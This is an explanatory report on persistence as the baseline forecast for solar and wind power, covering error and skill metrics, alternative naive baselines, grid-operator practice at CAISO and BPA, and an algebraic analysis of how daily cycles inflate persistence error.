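# Persistence as the baseline for solar and wind forecasting, and why daily cycles break it

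## The persistence forecast and how forecasts are scored

A persistence forecast assumes that the output of a solar plant or wind farm will stay at its current level. It needs one measurement and no model, and forecasters use it as the benchmark that more elaborate methods, from weather models to neural networks, have to beat. In solar forecasting, it is the simplest and most widely used reference, according to *Forecasting Solar Radiation and Photovoltaic Power* (Lorenz, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of a handbook on solar resource data. But persistence ignores the strong daily and yearly cycles in sunshine and the weaker ones often found in wind.

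If a solar plant and a wind farm are each producing 50 megawatts (MW) at 09:00, persistence forecasts that each will also produce 50 MW at 09:30 and at noon.

Suppose the sky over the solar plant stays cloudless and the date is near an equinox. Sunlight on level ground rises roughly with the sine of the sun's height above the horizon. By solar time, that sine grows by about 12% between 09:00 and 09:30, and by about 41% between 09:00 and noon. Output therefore climbs from 50 MW at 09:00 to about 56 MW at 09:30 and 71 MW at noon. The forecast issued at 09:00 is 6 MW too low after half an hour and 21 MW too low after three hours, and it will be too low by about as much on the next clear morning. In the afternoon the error changes sign, and a forecast issued at noon for 15:00 is 21 MW too high.

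The wind farm's output at noon depends on the weather system passing over it, and a front that arrives at 11:00 may double the output or halve it. The 09:00 reading therefore becomes less informative as the weather moves on. Wind does have cycles. *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (Voyant, Banes and colleagues, 2026) lists wind speed alongside solar irradiance (the power of sunlight per square metre) and electricity demand as series with strong daily and seasonal patterns. But no astronomical formula gives the wind at noon, whereas part of the change in the solar plant's output can be calculated in advance from the sun's position.

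### Horizons and the decisions behind them

The time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for is the horizon, written h. The boundaries between classes of horizon vary a little from author to author. Those of Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, are typical of solar practice:

- **Intra-hour**, from seconds to one hour. Plant operators use these forecasts to control ramps (sudden rises and falls in output), to charge and discharge batteries and to set inverters, the devices that convert a plant's direct current for the grid.
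- **Intra-day**, from one to six hours. Traders adjust their positions on the same day's market, and grid operators schedule reserves.
- **Day-ahead**, 24 to 48 hours. Producers bid into the next day's market, and operators decide which conventional power stations to start.

Longer horizons exist, for maintenance planning and project finance, but persistence plays little part there.

The best source of information depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the first few minutes, the best starting point is the plant's own meter, because any physical model begins with some error in its estimate of present conditions. Cameras pointed at the sky can follow individual clouds for another 10 to 20 minutes, and satellite images extend that to four to six hours. Beyond that, forecasters rely on numerical weather prediction, which uses physics to simulate the atmosphere forward from observations.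 Persistence is therefore strongest at the shortest horizons, where other methods add least, so a model's advantage over it can look small at ten minutes and large at six hours.

A forecast may use only what the forecaster knew when issuing it. Khan and colleagues point out that many studies described as forecasts instead map the weather at time t to the plant's output at the same time t. Such a model can fill gaps in a record or reveal a faulty panel, but its accuracy doesn't show whether a forecast issued in advance would have beaten persistence.

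### Scoring a forecast

The plain average of the errors is a poor score. At the solar plant above, the morning's underestimates and the afternoon's overestimates would nearly cancel, and persistence would look almost perfect. The usual remedy is to square each error before averaging and to take the root at the end. With n forecasts F and the corresponding observations O, the root mean squared error, as the Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Metrics* (the documentation of a platform for evaluating solar forecasts) define it, is

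RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (F − O)² ]

Suppose a 100 MW wind farm records outputs of 30, 28, 32, 28 and 36 MW at half-hour intervals. Persistence forecasts each reading by repeating the one before, so its four errors are +2, −4, +4 and −8 MW. The squared errors are 4, 16, 16 and 64, which average 25, so the RMSE is 5 MW. The last error accounts for 64 of the 100 in the sum of squares.

Whether large errors deserve the extra weight that squaring gives them depends on what they cost. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, Messner, Pinson and colleagues (2020) recommend the squared measure where small errors are cheap and large ones disproportionately expensive, but concede that almost no wind power application has such costs. Costs proportional to the error are far more common, and the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring sign) suits them better. Most comparisons between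 persistence and its rivals nevertheless use RMSE, which is conveniently in the same unit as the quantity being forecast.

An error of 5 MW is large for a small wind farm but trivial for a national fleet, so researchers divide the RMSE by a reference value to get the normalised RMSE, or nRMSE. Studies of solar irradiance generally divide by the mean measured irradiance, usually over daylight hours only. Wind power studies divide by installed capacity, as do many studies of solar power output. The wind farm above has an nRMSE of 5% when the error is divided by capacity, and 16% when it is divided by the farm's average output of 31 MW over the four target times.

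A percentage error means little unless the reader knows the divisor, and overlooking it can mislead anyone comparing solar with wind. For a plant whose mean output is a fifth of its capacity, an error of 10% of capacity is 50% of mean output. Khan and colleagues report a day-ahead nRMSE of 11.6% of capacity for a rooftop-sized plant of 16.32 kilowatts in Porto, so the typical error is about 1.9 kilowatts.

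The skill score avoids the divisor by comparing two forecasts on the same data:

skill = 1 − RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the baseline

If another model had forecast 32, 28, 32 and 32 MW for the four half-hours, its errors would have been +4, −4, +4 and −4 MW, and its RMSE would have been 4 MW. Its skill against persistence would have been 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, or 20%. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

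Skill makes it easier to compare forecasts for windy and calm sites, or cloudy and clear ones, because a site that is hard for the model is usually hard for the baseline too. But skill depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Against a baseline with an RMSE of 8 MW, the same model would show a skill of 50% without having improved. In *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, Yang and colleagues (2020) therefore asked solar researchers to settle on one baseline, a weighted average of persistence and the long-run mean.

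Four readings are too few to compare forecasts, and even 200 can mislead. Messner and colleagues fitted one model to minimise squared errors and another to minimise absolute errors, using day-ahead wind forecasts for a single Australian wind farm. Over 6,789 test hours, the absolute-error model had the lower mean absolute error, as expected, at 13.5% of capacity against 14.3%. Over the first 200 of those hours, it had the higher error, at 14.0% against 12.9%. Wind in one hour resembles wind in the next, so 200 successive hours provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

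### Mean, variance and autocorrelation

That resemblance between successive readings is what persistence lives on, and it has a standard measure. It takes three quantities to set up.

The mean, μ, is the average of the series. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the readings from the mean, and its square root σ, the standard deviation, expresses the typical spread in the original units. The autocorrelation at lag h relates readings taken h apart:

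ρ(h) = average of [ (X(t) − μ) · (X(t+h) − μ) ] / σ²

Here X(t) is the reading at time t. If above-average readings tend to be followed by above-average readings h later, the products are mostly positive and so is ρ(h). A value near 1 means the departure from the mean is almost unchanged h later, and a value near 0 means the present reading has almost no linear relationship to the later one. If ρ(h) is negative, above-average readings tend to be followed by below-average ones.

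*Persistence in Complex Systems* (Salcedo-Sanz, Casillas-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) uses "persistence" for this kind of memory in a series, and for the related tendency of a system to remain in one state. A persistence forecast assumes that the memory is strong at the forecast horizon.

The formula assumes that the mean μ and variance σ² are constant and that the correlation depends only on the gap h, so the time of day makes no difference. A series with these properties is called stationary (strictly, "weakly stationary", since the condition covers only means, variances and correlations).

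Irradiance, by contrast, has a mean and variance that depend on the time of day. At a weather station in June, noon readings have a high average and vary widely, because a clear sky might give 900 watts per square metre (W/m²) and a thick cloud 150. Readings from just after dawn are all small, so their average is low and they can't vary much. The correlation between readings three hours apart can also depend on the time of day, because a 09:00 reading may not predict noon as well as a 15:00 reading predicts 18:00.

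The dependence is orderly, though, since tomorrow's noon resembles today's. A series is periodically non-stationary if its statistics change with time but repeat after a fixed period T. Voyant and colleagues write the conditions as

μ(t+T) = μ(t), σ²(t+T) = σ²(t), C(t+T, h) = C(t, h)

where C(t, h), the covariance, is the average product of the departures at t and t+h, each taken from the mean for its own hour. The correlation then needs two arguments and two standard deviations:

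ρ(t, h) = C(t, h) / [ σ(t) · σ(t+h) ]

This property is also called cyclostationarity or periodic correlation. For sunlight, T is 24 hours, but the cycle repeats only approximately because the time of dawn changes with the seasons. Forecasters usually deal with this by keeping separate averages for each hour of each month or season. At night the standard deviation is zero, so the correlation is undefined.

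The result of applying the stationary formula to such a series is easy to misread. Raw irradiance has a strongly positive autocorrelation at 24 hours and a negative one at 12 hours, mostly because of the cycle of day and night. Neither value is much help in predicting whether this morning's clouds will last into the afternoon.

### The naive forecasts

Solar forecasters use the clear-sky index to separate the effect of clouds from that of the sun's position. The index is the measured irradiance divided by the irradiance that a cloudless sky would give at the same moment. A clear-sky model computes the cloudless value from the sun's position and the state of the atmosphere. If the cloudless value at 09:00 is 500 W/m² and the measured value is 400 W/m², the index is 0.8. Khan and colleagues apply the same method to power, dividing a plant's output by the output it would have under a clear sky,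 given its capacity and usual losses.

The index gives a better persistence forecast, though there are several other simple alternatives. In the table, I_clr is the clear-sky irradiance, μ is the long-run average, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 on the latest reading. The choice of w depends on correlations.

| Forecast | Value given for time t+h | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | X(t) | Nothing changes. |
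| Smart persistence | [X(t) / I_clr(t)] · I_clr(t+h) | Cloudiness stays the same while the sun moves. |
| Cyclic persistence | X(t+h−T) | The same hour of the previous cycle, usually yesterday, repeats itself. |
| Climatology | μ, or μ(t+h) in the hourly version | The present reading is irrelevant and the average will do. |
| CLIPER | w · X(t) + (1−w) · μ | The value drifts from the present reading back towards the average. |
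| BLEND | w · X(t) + (1−w) · X(t+h−T) | The truth lies between the present reading and yesterday's value for the target hour. |

CLIPER is short for "climatology and persistence"; BLEND is the proposal of Voyant and colleagues.

Suppose the 09:00 reading is 400 W/m², the clear-sky value rises from 500 at 09:00 to 700 at noon, yesterday's noon reading was 620, and the average June noon reading is 500. For noon today, simple persistence gives 400, smart persistence 560, cyclic persistence 620 and hourly climatology 500. With equal weights, CLIPER using the noon average gives 450 and BLEND gives 510. These forecasts differ by up to 220 W/m², and each method has been used somewhere as "the" naive baseline.

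Solar values can be divided by a clear-sky curve, but wind has no equivalent. Voyant and colleagues allow any positive reference curve in its place, such as the average daily profile, but that profile only captures what the wind usually does at each hour. The clear-sky curve, by contrast, is an upper limit that can be calculated in advance from physics, apart from exceptions caused by individual clouds.

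Papers name these forecasts differently, so a claim that a model "beats persistence by 30%" could refer to any of several baselines. Lorenz and colleagues call the forecast in the second row of the table "scaled persistence", and keep "smart persistence" for a version that averages the clear-sky index over a past period as long as the forecast horizon. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) also uses "smart" for an average of recent index values, and calls the unaveraged version plain persistence. At the day-ahead horizon, Khan and colleagues use "persistence" to mean the previous day's value at the same hour, which this report calls cyclic persistence. Their day-ahead smart persistence takes its index from 48 hours earlier, because a forecast issued in the morning for the whole of the next day cannot use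 that afternoon's readings.

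## Why persistence remains the default benchmark

Of the six simple forecasts, researchers usually choose some form of persistence as their baseline. Most of their reasons are about convenience, which is the same at every horizon. The other reason is accuracy, which declines as the horizon grows.

### The case for persistence

A new solar plant can have a persistence forecast as soon as its meter sends a first reading, but a trained forecast needs past data. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, needs at least 30 consecutive days of good production and weather data before it can train forecasting models for a plant, according to its market rulebook (*Market Operations BPM Appendices*, 2026). Hourly climatology needs a year of readings to cover every season, and several years to limit the effect of one unusual summer.

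Persistence also has no settings, so nobody can fit it badly. A researcher who compares a new neural network with an older one can make the new one look better by tuning the old one less carefully, perhaps without noticing. Even simple statistical models need careful fitting. When Voyant and colleagues fitted two classical methods of extrapolating a series, Holt–Winters and Theta, they averaged ten runs of the parameter search because a single search can settle on a poor solution. Two people who apply simple persistence to the same readings get the same forecast. Voyant and colleagues say persistence is the "universal benchmark" because it is simple, needs no calibration and takes negligible computation.

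A weather model might seem a more serious opponent, but turning one into a benchmark takes many small decisions. Holmgren, Lorenzo and colleagues, in *Benchmark Solar Power Forecasts*, ran into these when they planned the reference forecasts for the Solar Forecast Arbiter. The US government's weather models are free to use. But the accessible archives were short, the available variables differed from one model to another, and irradiance was sometimes missing. Where it was, they suggested estimating irradiance from cloud cover:

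irradiance = I_clr · [0.35 + 0.65 · (1 − c)]

Here c is the fraction of the sky covered by clouds. A half-covered sky gives 67.5% of the clear-sky value, and a fully covered one gives 35%, no matter how thick the clouds are.

Forecasters must next decide how to fill in the hours between the model's three-hourly values. Holmgren and colleagues tried two methods for a simulated plant with panels that follow the sun. One interpolated the cloud cover to five-minute steps and then computed power. The other computed power every three hours and interpolated the results, and this method predicted significantly more generation around sunrise and sunset. Two teams could therefore start from the same weather model and end up with different benchmarks.

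Persistence is also hard to manipulate, which matters when money depends on the comparison. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, warn buyers about vendors who skip periods that look difficult during a trial. Anyone who has the plant's readings can compute persistence afterwards for the same periods the vendor forecast. If the vendor left out the stormy hours, the error of persistence will usually fall too, so the vendor gains less in skill score than in RMSE. Persistence does not protect against the other trick they describe, delivering a forecast late and using the newer data.

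Persistence is also a good forecast over the first few minutes. Lorenz and colleagues find that, at very short horizons, forecasts that start from accurate on-site measurements typically have smaller errors than satellite methods or weather models have at the very start of their runs, before they have forecast anything. A model can't beat persistence in the first few minutes if its estimate of the present is worse than persistence's forecast for those minutes. This advantage depends on the on-site measurements, so persistence is more uncertain at those horizons when it starts from a satellite or camera estimate instead. Persistence is a demanding benchmark, but statistical models that use the same live measurements can improve on it.

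Unfortunately, persistence stays convenient even at horizons where it is no longer accurate. A researcher forecasting six hours ahead still finds it free, quick and reproducible, even if the current reading has become a poor predictor.

### The rule and the guidance

Weather forecasters had a standard for choosing the reference in a skill score long before solar and wind power became large industries. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, described it as generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. When recent values become less useful for prediction as the horizon grows, that method is persistence at short horizons and climatology at long ones.

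More than 30 years earlier, meteorologists had worked out when persistence is better than climatology and when it is worse. At about the same time, they had also shown that a weighted combination of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that these results had made "relatively little if any impact" on how forecasters verified their work.

Murphy's analysis suggests that persistence remains the default partly because a more accurate reference lowers every forecast's skill score. Murphy expected the scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if forecasters adopted the combination of persistence and climatology. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 60 W/m², persistence 100, climatology 90 and the best combination of the two 83. The model's skill is 40% against persistence, 33% against climatology and 28% against the combination. The first forecasters to switch to the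 combination will therefore look worse than equally accurate rivals who still report skill against persistence.

The combination also lets a study that covers horizons from ten minutes to two days use one baseline instead of switching partway through its results. The combination puts less weight on the latest reading as the correlation weakens, so it moves smoothly from close to persistence to close to climatology.

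Solar forecasters took up the idea in 2020. In the review *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, 33 researchers wrote that verification was still far from standard despite several earlier attempts. They "highly recommended" that studies report an RMSE skill score against the optimal combination of climatology and persistence, called CLIPER. With a common measure and baseline, they argued, readers could compare different models across places and periods, "with appropriate caveats". They also advised researchers to examine the whole joint distribution of forecasts and observations, because they didn't think one number was enough. The distribution can show, for example, that a model forecasts too much sun on cloudy days and too little on clear ones.

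Four years later, the solar handbook gave the recommendation less prominence, even though Elke Lorenz, the lead author of its forecasting chapter, was one of the 33. The chapter presents the versions of persistence first, as the most widely used definitions, and then offers the combination as an "advanced" alternative for cases where long-term irradiance measurements are available. That condition is reasonable for a newly built plant, but it's a weak excuse for skipping the combination in a machine-learning study, because anyone who has trained a neural network on two years of readings already has the data needed to estimate an average and a correlation.

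Holmgren and colleagues wanted benchmarks that would be available throughout the United States, free or easy to implement, and both informative and acceptable to the buyers and makers of forecasts. People disagreed about what "easy" meant. A researcher with a supercomputer might count a specialised solar weather model as easy, while others had in mind nothing harder than repeating a measured value. One stakeholder proposed that a researcher should be able to download and run the software within 30 minutes.

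Their plan divides the work at one hour:

- **Within the hour**, the benchmarks are persistence of the measured value, persistence corrected for the sun's position, and an autoregressive moving-average model, which computes the next value from recent values and recent errors and which needs fitting to the site.
- **From one hour to seven days ahead**, the benchmarks come from the government's weather models.

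Uncorrected persistence is on the list partly because the data needed to correct it, either a description of the plant or a history of its output, may be unavailable. For forecasts more than an hour ahead, the plan instead uses a weather model as the benchmark, a different solution from the 2020 review's. A weather model can account for an approaching front, which an average of past readings cannot, but using one brings back all the decisions about cloud cover and interpolation.

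Industry guidance covers wind and solar together and puts more weight on how to run a comparison. Its main text is the *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection* from IEA Wind, a research collaboration under the International Energy Agency. Elsevier published the second and newest edition in November 2022. According to that edition, the main additions were probabilistic forecasts, data formats and worked examples of evaluation.

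The first edition, by Möhrlen and colleagues, set out principles that apply to any baseline. An evaluation should be representative of the conditions in which the user will rely on the forecast, large enough to separate skill from luck, and relevant to the user's decisions. They start from the common rule of thumb of 30 independent cases. Because weather stays correlated for three or four days, a continuous trial needs 90 to 120 days. Beating persistence over three weeks in June is therefore only weak evidence of a new model's skill. They also hold that no metric is best for every use, and for the same reason a single baseline is unlikely to suit every horizon.

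Möhrlen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that standardisation had only just started, and it is still unfinished. In *Forecasting for the Weather Driven Energy System*, the 2025 annual report of IEA Wind's forecasting group, Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen describe work with the International Electrotechnical Commission on a technical specification, TS 63531. It would let users compare forecast errors across countries and providers. Draxl and colleagues also consider the gap between academic knowledge and industry practice "still large".

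### The habit in published research

Researchers also use persistence at horizons much longer than those where it works best. In *The cost of day-ahead solar forecasting errors in the United States*, Wang, Millstein and colleagues studied 667 solar plants from 2012 to 2019. They used two forecasts, one from a US weather model and one from persistence, which they describe as a simple approach. For day-ahead forecasts, this presumably means cyclic persistence, since repeating a 09:00 reading would predict solar output at midnight.

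To measure how much attention researchers give to persistence itself, Voyant and colleagues searched the bibliographic databases Scopus, CrossRef and OpenAlex with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model used to compare the meanings of sentences. They found 86 publications on persistence-based forecasting from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 37% (about 32) analysed persistence explicitly, and 14% (about 12) proposed extensions to it. Voyant and colleagues conclude that researchers treat persistence mainly as a benchmark and seldom study it.

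That is plausible, but the screening supports it only weakly. The search selected the 86 papers for their link to persistence, so they can't show what share of all solar and wind forecasting papers use it as a baseline, or how many of those should have used something stronger. The databases mostly hold titles, abstracts and bibliographic details, so the search could easily miss a paper that examines persistence carefully but doesn't mention it in the abstract. With so few papers, misclassifying four would move either percentage by almost five points. A low count of extensions also doesn't show that the field has neglected a problem, because researchers may have decided that the existing versions were good enough, or worked on better forecasts instead of better baselines. Voyant and colleagues were proposing an extension of their own, so they had some reason to prefer neglect as the explanation.

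### Persistence in grid operation

Grid operators use persistence as a working forecast, and researchers use it as a benchmark for their models. CAISO has dispatched wind and solar plants with it since 18 April 2018.

CAISO's market software calculates every five minutes how much each plant should produce. Motley (2023), in *Advances in the use of wind and solar forecasting*, explains that CAISO was already paying outside companies for forecasts but built its own persistence forecast to use newer readings. For the five-minute delivery period beginning at 14:05, the old process collected readings from the plants between 13:45 and 13:50 and sent them to a vendor, which produced a forecast by 13:53. CAISO's forecasting system then processed the result in time for the market run at 13:57. The persistence forecast uses readings from 13:56 and goes straight into the same run. By the middle of the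 delivery period, the newest reading used in the vendor's forecast was 17.5 minutes old, compared with 11.5 minutes for the persistence forecast.

Motley (2021) reported in *DOE Solar Forecasting Workshop* that the five-minute dispatch forecast had improved by 33% for wind and 40% for solar since the change. By 2023, persistence showed a 50% improvement over the vendors' forecasts.

These figures don't isolate the effect of persistence. The 2021 numbers compare periods before and after the change, and CAISO also put two forecast providers into production in July 2018 and refined its persistence method that October. The 2017 solar data, in the comparison that Motley later showed, include output that the market had held down. More importantly, persistence had fresher data than the forecasts it was compared with. A vendor's model that received the 13:56 reading and produced a forecast instantly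 might have done as well or better. CAISO's experience does show that, at this horizon, a six-minute delay can reduce accuracy more than a sophisticated model improves it.

Motley does not specify whether the solar forecast allows for the sun's movement. The correction would matter even over this short horizon. For level panels under a clear sky near an equinox, output rises by about 5% in the 11.5 minutes after 09:00. That is only 2.4 MW at a plant producing 50 MW, but a grid operator has to consider the whole fleet. Cloud errors partly cancel across the fleet because one plant often brightens while another darkens, but errors from ignoring the sun's movement add up because the sun climbs over all the plants at once.

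Persistence needs only one measurement, but a wind farm's metered output is not always the right one. When prices or congestion lead CAISO to hold a farm below its potential, the meter records the reduced output. A forecast that repeated this reading would carry the restriction forward as if the weather had caused it. CAISO therefore asks plants to also send their "high sustainable limit", which is what they could produce in the current conditions without any market signal. According to Motley, persistence can stay on in every interval as long as that figure is of good quality.

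Under CAISO's market rules of May 2026, persistence is still the normal forecast for the real-time runs. When CAISO orders a plant not to exceed its dispatch target, the software switches to the forecast from CAISO's main forecasting system. For later hours, where persistence is weaker, the market uses outside forecasts, which cover the next seven hours in five-minute steps and the following day hour by hour.

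The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, uses persistence for planning. It has to decide years in advance how much generating capacity to hold in reserve against errors in wind and solar plants' schedules, so it needs to estimate how large those errors will be. In its *Rate Case Workshop* (2012), BPA assumed that wind farms' hourly schedules would be as accurate as 30-minute persistence.

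For the fiscal years 2026 to 2028, BPA's *Generation Inputs Study* assumes that existing wind farms follow a forecast from a weather model. Persistence stands in for wind farms not yet built, for gaps in the wind forecasts, and for every solar plant. BPA calls the wind version "35/60": the output 35 minutes before the hour becomes the schedule for the full 60 minutes. The solar version, "35/15", takes a new reading for each quarter of an hour and then averages the four into one hourly schedule. For the hour from 09:00 to 10:00, the readings are these:

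| Quarter-hour | Wind reading | Solar reading |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:15 | 08:24–08:25 | 08:24–08:25 |
| 09:15–09:30 | 08:24–08:25 | 08:39–08:40 |
| 09:30–09:45 | 08:24–08:25 | 08:54–08:55 |
| 09:45–10:00 | 08:24–08:25 | 09:09–09:10 |

The wind reading is therefore 95 minutes old by the end of the hour. The last solar reading comes nine minutes into the hour, so nobody could have issued the averaged schedule at 09:00. The schedule stands in for the accuracy BPA expects of solar schedules.

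BPA's solar formula repeats past output with no correction for the sun's movement, even though the agency already calculates the sun's height and direction for every minute of the year to simulate solar plants that haven't been built. For level panels on a clear morning near an equinox, the four readings in the table average 16% less than the plant's true output over the hour. The real shortfall should be smaller, because BPA assumes panels that follow the sun and inverters that cap output around midday, both of which flatten the daily curve.

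## How daily cycles enter the error of a persistence forecast

On an ordinary day, the error of a solar persistence forecast combines the predictable movement of the sun with the effect of clouds, which varies from day to day. A few lines of algebra separate the two and give the hours at which the average for the target hour is a better forecast than the latest reading.

### Splitting the squared error

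We use readings from several Junes, taken only at the hour when the forecaster issues the forecast (the issue hour) and at the target hour. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation at the issue hour, and m' and s' the mean and standard deviation at the target hour. Let r, short for ρ(t, h), be the correlation between the two readings.

The error of persistence is X(t) − X(t+h). For any forecast, the mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error of persistence is m − m'. The variance of a difference between two readings is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is r·s·s'. So

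MSE = (m' − m)² + s² + s'² − 2rss'

Because s² + s'² equals (s' − s)² + 2ss', this becomes

MSE = (m' − m)² + (s' − s)² + 2ss'(1 − r)

The formula is exact even if the readings don't follow a bell curve. Hydrologists use a similar split to diagnose their models. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) uses one to compare a model's output with observations. With persistence, the model output is the same station's record from a time h earlier.

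Invented but plausible irradiance figures, in W/m², show how large each term can be. At 09:00, the forecaster issues one forecast for 09:30 and another for noon.

| | 09:00 to 09:30 | 09:00 to 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Means, m and m' | 350 and 410 | 350 and 650 |
| Standard deviations, s and s' | 120 and 130 | 120 and 200 |
| Correlation, r | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cycle in the mean, (m' − m)² | 3,600 (53%) | 90,000 (75%) |
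| Cycle in the variance, (s' − s)² | 100 (1%) | 6,400 (5%) |
| Imperfect correlation, 2ss'(1 − r) | 3,120 (46%) | 24,000 (20%) |
| MSE of persistence | 6,820 | 120,400 |
| RMSE of persistence | 83 | 347 |
| RMSE of hourly climatology | 130 | 200 |

**The daily cycle in mean irradiance** makes the noon forecast 300 W/m² too low on average. This part of the error repeats every day, so a forecaster who knows the average irradiance at noon and at the time the forecast is made can remove it without knowing anything about today's clouds.

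**The cycle in the variance** has a less obvious effect on the error. Suppose r were 1, so that a morning one standard deviation duller than usual always led to a noon one standard deviation duller than usual. A dull 09:00 reading of 230 would then precede a noon reading of 450, and a bright one of 470 would precede 850. Persistence would be 220 too low after the dull morning and 380 too low after the bright one. The rise in the mean contributes 300 to both errors. The change in variance subtracts 80 from the first and adds 80 to the second, because persistence carries forward a departure of 120 from the mean when the departure at noon is 200.

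The spread grows towards noon for much the same reason as the mean does. A cloud that blocks half the light removes more watts when the sun is high. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*, point out that the size of forecast errors therefore follows the daily and yearly cycles of the sun. They calculate the MSE of the clear-sky index, then convert it to irradiance by multiplying it by the mean square of the clear-sky irradiance. An RMSE of 0.2 in the index becomes 100 W/m² when the clear-sky irradiance is 500 W/m², and 140 W/m² when it is 700 W/m². They treat this conversion, which assumes that the index is stationary, as an approximation.

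**Imperfect correlation** accounts for the error from clouds that arrive or clear between the two hours. Its size depends on the standard deviations as well as on r. With r at 0.9, it adds 8,000 to the MSE when both standard deviations are 200, but only 500 when both are 50. r also has a daily cycle, for instance where fog often burns off during the morning.

The balance between the terms shifts with the horizon. Over short horizons, the mean changes roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, so its contribution to the squared error grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The loss of correlation, 1 − r, often grows more nearly in proportion to the horizon. In the example, lengthening the horizon from half an hour to three hours multiplies the mean's contribution by 25 and the contribution from imperfect correlation by about 8.

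When a forecast is issued at one night hour for another, every term in the MSE is zero and persistence is perfect. If half the forecasts in a test are of this kind, including them lowers the RMSE by 29%, although the daytime forecasts are no more accurate. When a forecast is issued before dawn for a daylight hour, the reading at the time of issue is always zero, so m and s are zero and the MSE is m'² + s'². For a forecast of 09:00, the RMSE would be 370 W/m², more than the average reading at that hour.

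### When the hourly average is the better forecast

Hourly climatology forecasts m' every day, so its MSE is s'². Persistence is more accurate when

(m' − m)² + s² + s'² − 2rss' < s'²

The s'² cancels, which leaves a condition on the correlation:

r > [ (m' − m)² + s² ] / (2ss')

For the 09:30 forecast, persistence beats the hourly average if r exceeds 0.58. Since r is 0.9, it wins comfortably, even though the change in the mean accounts for more than half of its squared error. For noon, r would have to exceed about 2.2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so persistence would lose however steady the clouds were. Even with r at 1, its RMSE would be 310 W/m², compared with 200 W/m² for the hourly average.

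Voyant and colleagues derive the same algebra differently. In an appendix, they expand the MSE of a weighted average of the present reading and the hourly mean, then solve for the best weight on the present reading. Persistence beats hourly climatology exactly when that weight is more than one half.

The condition is easier to read when the two standard deviations are equal:

r > ½ + ½ · [ (m' − m) / s ]²

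If the mean doesn't move either, the series is stationary across these two hours, and persistence wins when r is above one half. The more the mean moves, the higher r must be. Once the mean has moved by one standard deviation, r would have to exceed 1, so persistence cannot win.

That limit suggests why sun and wind should behave so differently. Suppose the average wind speed at a site rises from 7 to 8 metres per second between morning and afternoon, with a standard deviation of 3 at both times. The mean has moved by a third of a standard deviation, and the required correlation is 0.56, barely above the stationary value. Voyant and colleagues write that persistence "rapidly loses validity beyond intra-hour horizons" for both irradiance and wind speed. The algebra makes that plausible for raw irradiance during a pronounced morning rise. For wind, whether the claim holds depends on the size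 of the site's daily cycle relative to its ordinary variability, and on how fast r falls.

In the stationary case, the MSE of persistence is 2s²(1 − r). As the horizon lengthens and r falls to zero, the MSE rises to 2s², twice that of climatology, which makes the RMSE 41% higher. Both forecasts have an error from the outcome's variance around the mean, s², but persistence adds the variance of a reading that is no longer correlated with the outcome. If r is negative, the MSE of persistence exceeds 2s².

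*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) describes persistence as very reliable when a series varies little, but quick to become ineffective with "very noisy, periodic or trending signals". Noise lowers r, a trend moves the mean, and a daily cycle can change all five quantities in the formula.

### The cost of ignoring the clock

The one-half rule is attractive because it needs only one number. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination*, a short 2019 note in *Solar Energy*, derives the relationship between the naive forecasts and concludes that the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon is the main guide to choosing between them. That is right for a stationary series. For raw irradiance, the rule still correctly determines whether persistence beats the overall mean, but not whether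 it beats the average for that time of day.

Suppose the hourly mean of a series follows a 24-hour sine wave with an amplitude of 300. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 120 at every hour, and that the correlation r between any two readings three hours apart is 0.5. Pooling all the hours gives a total variance of 59,400, with 45,000 from the sine wave and 14,400 from the weather. The pooled autocorrelation at three hours is 0.66, mostly because of the sine wave. This is above one half, so the rule favours persistence.

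In this example, persistence beats the single all-hours mean, with an average RMSE of 202 against 244, but hourly climatology has an RMSE of 120. The pooled autocorrelation compares persistence only with the all-hours mean, the weaker version of climatology. A researcher who relied on it would choose persistence, which has 68% more error than hourly climatology, even though hourly climatology needs only a table of hourly averages.

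*Cyclostationarity* (Gardner, Napolitano and Paura, 2006) reviews the theory of series with periodic statistics. It cites the result that shifting such a series by a random amount, with every shift within one period equally likely, makes it stationary. Pooling data from all hours of the day has the same effect, so the single mean, variance and autocorrelation properly describe the series for a forecaster who doesn't know what time it is.

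### After the mean has gone

One of the simplest corrected forecasts subtracts each hour's average and applies persistence to the remaining anomaly. This removes the mean term from the error. For the forecast from 09:00 to noon, the MSE falls from 120,400 to 30,400 and the RMSE from 347 to 174, which is better than hourly climatology's 200. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore useful, although the error from the sun's movement obscured this in raw persistence.

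The cycle in the variance now supplies 21% of the squared error instead of 5%, and imperfect correlation supplies the other 79%. The break-even condition also changes. With equal means it is

r > s / (2s')

and the direction in which the spread is moving becomes decisive. If the spread doubles between the issue hour and the target hour, a correlation of 0.25 is enough. If it halves, the required correlation is already 1.

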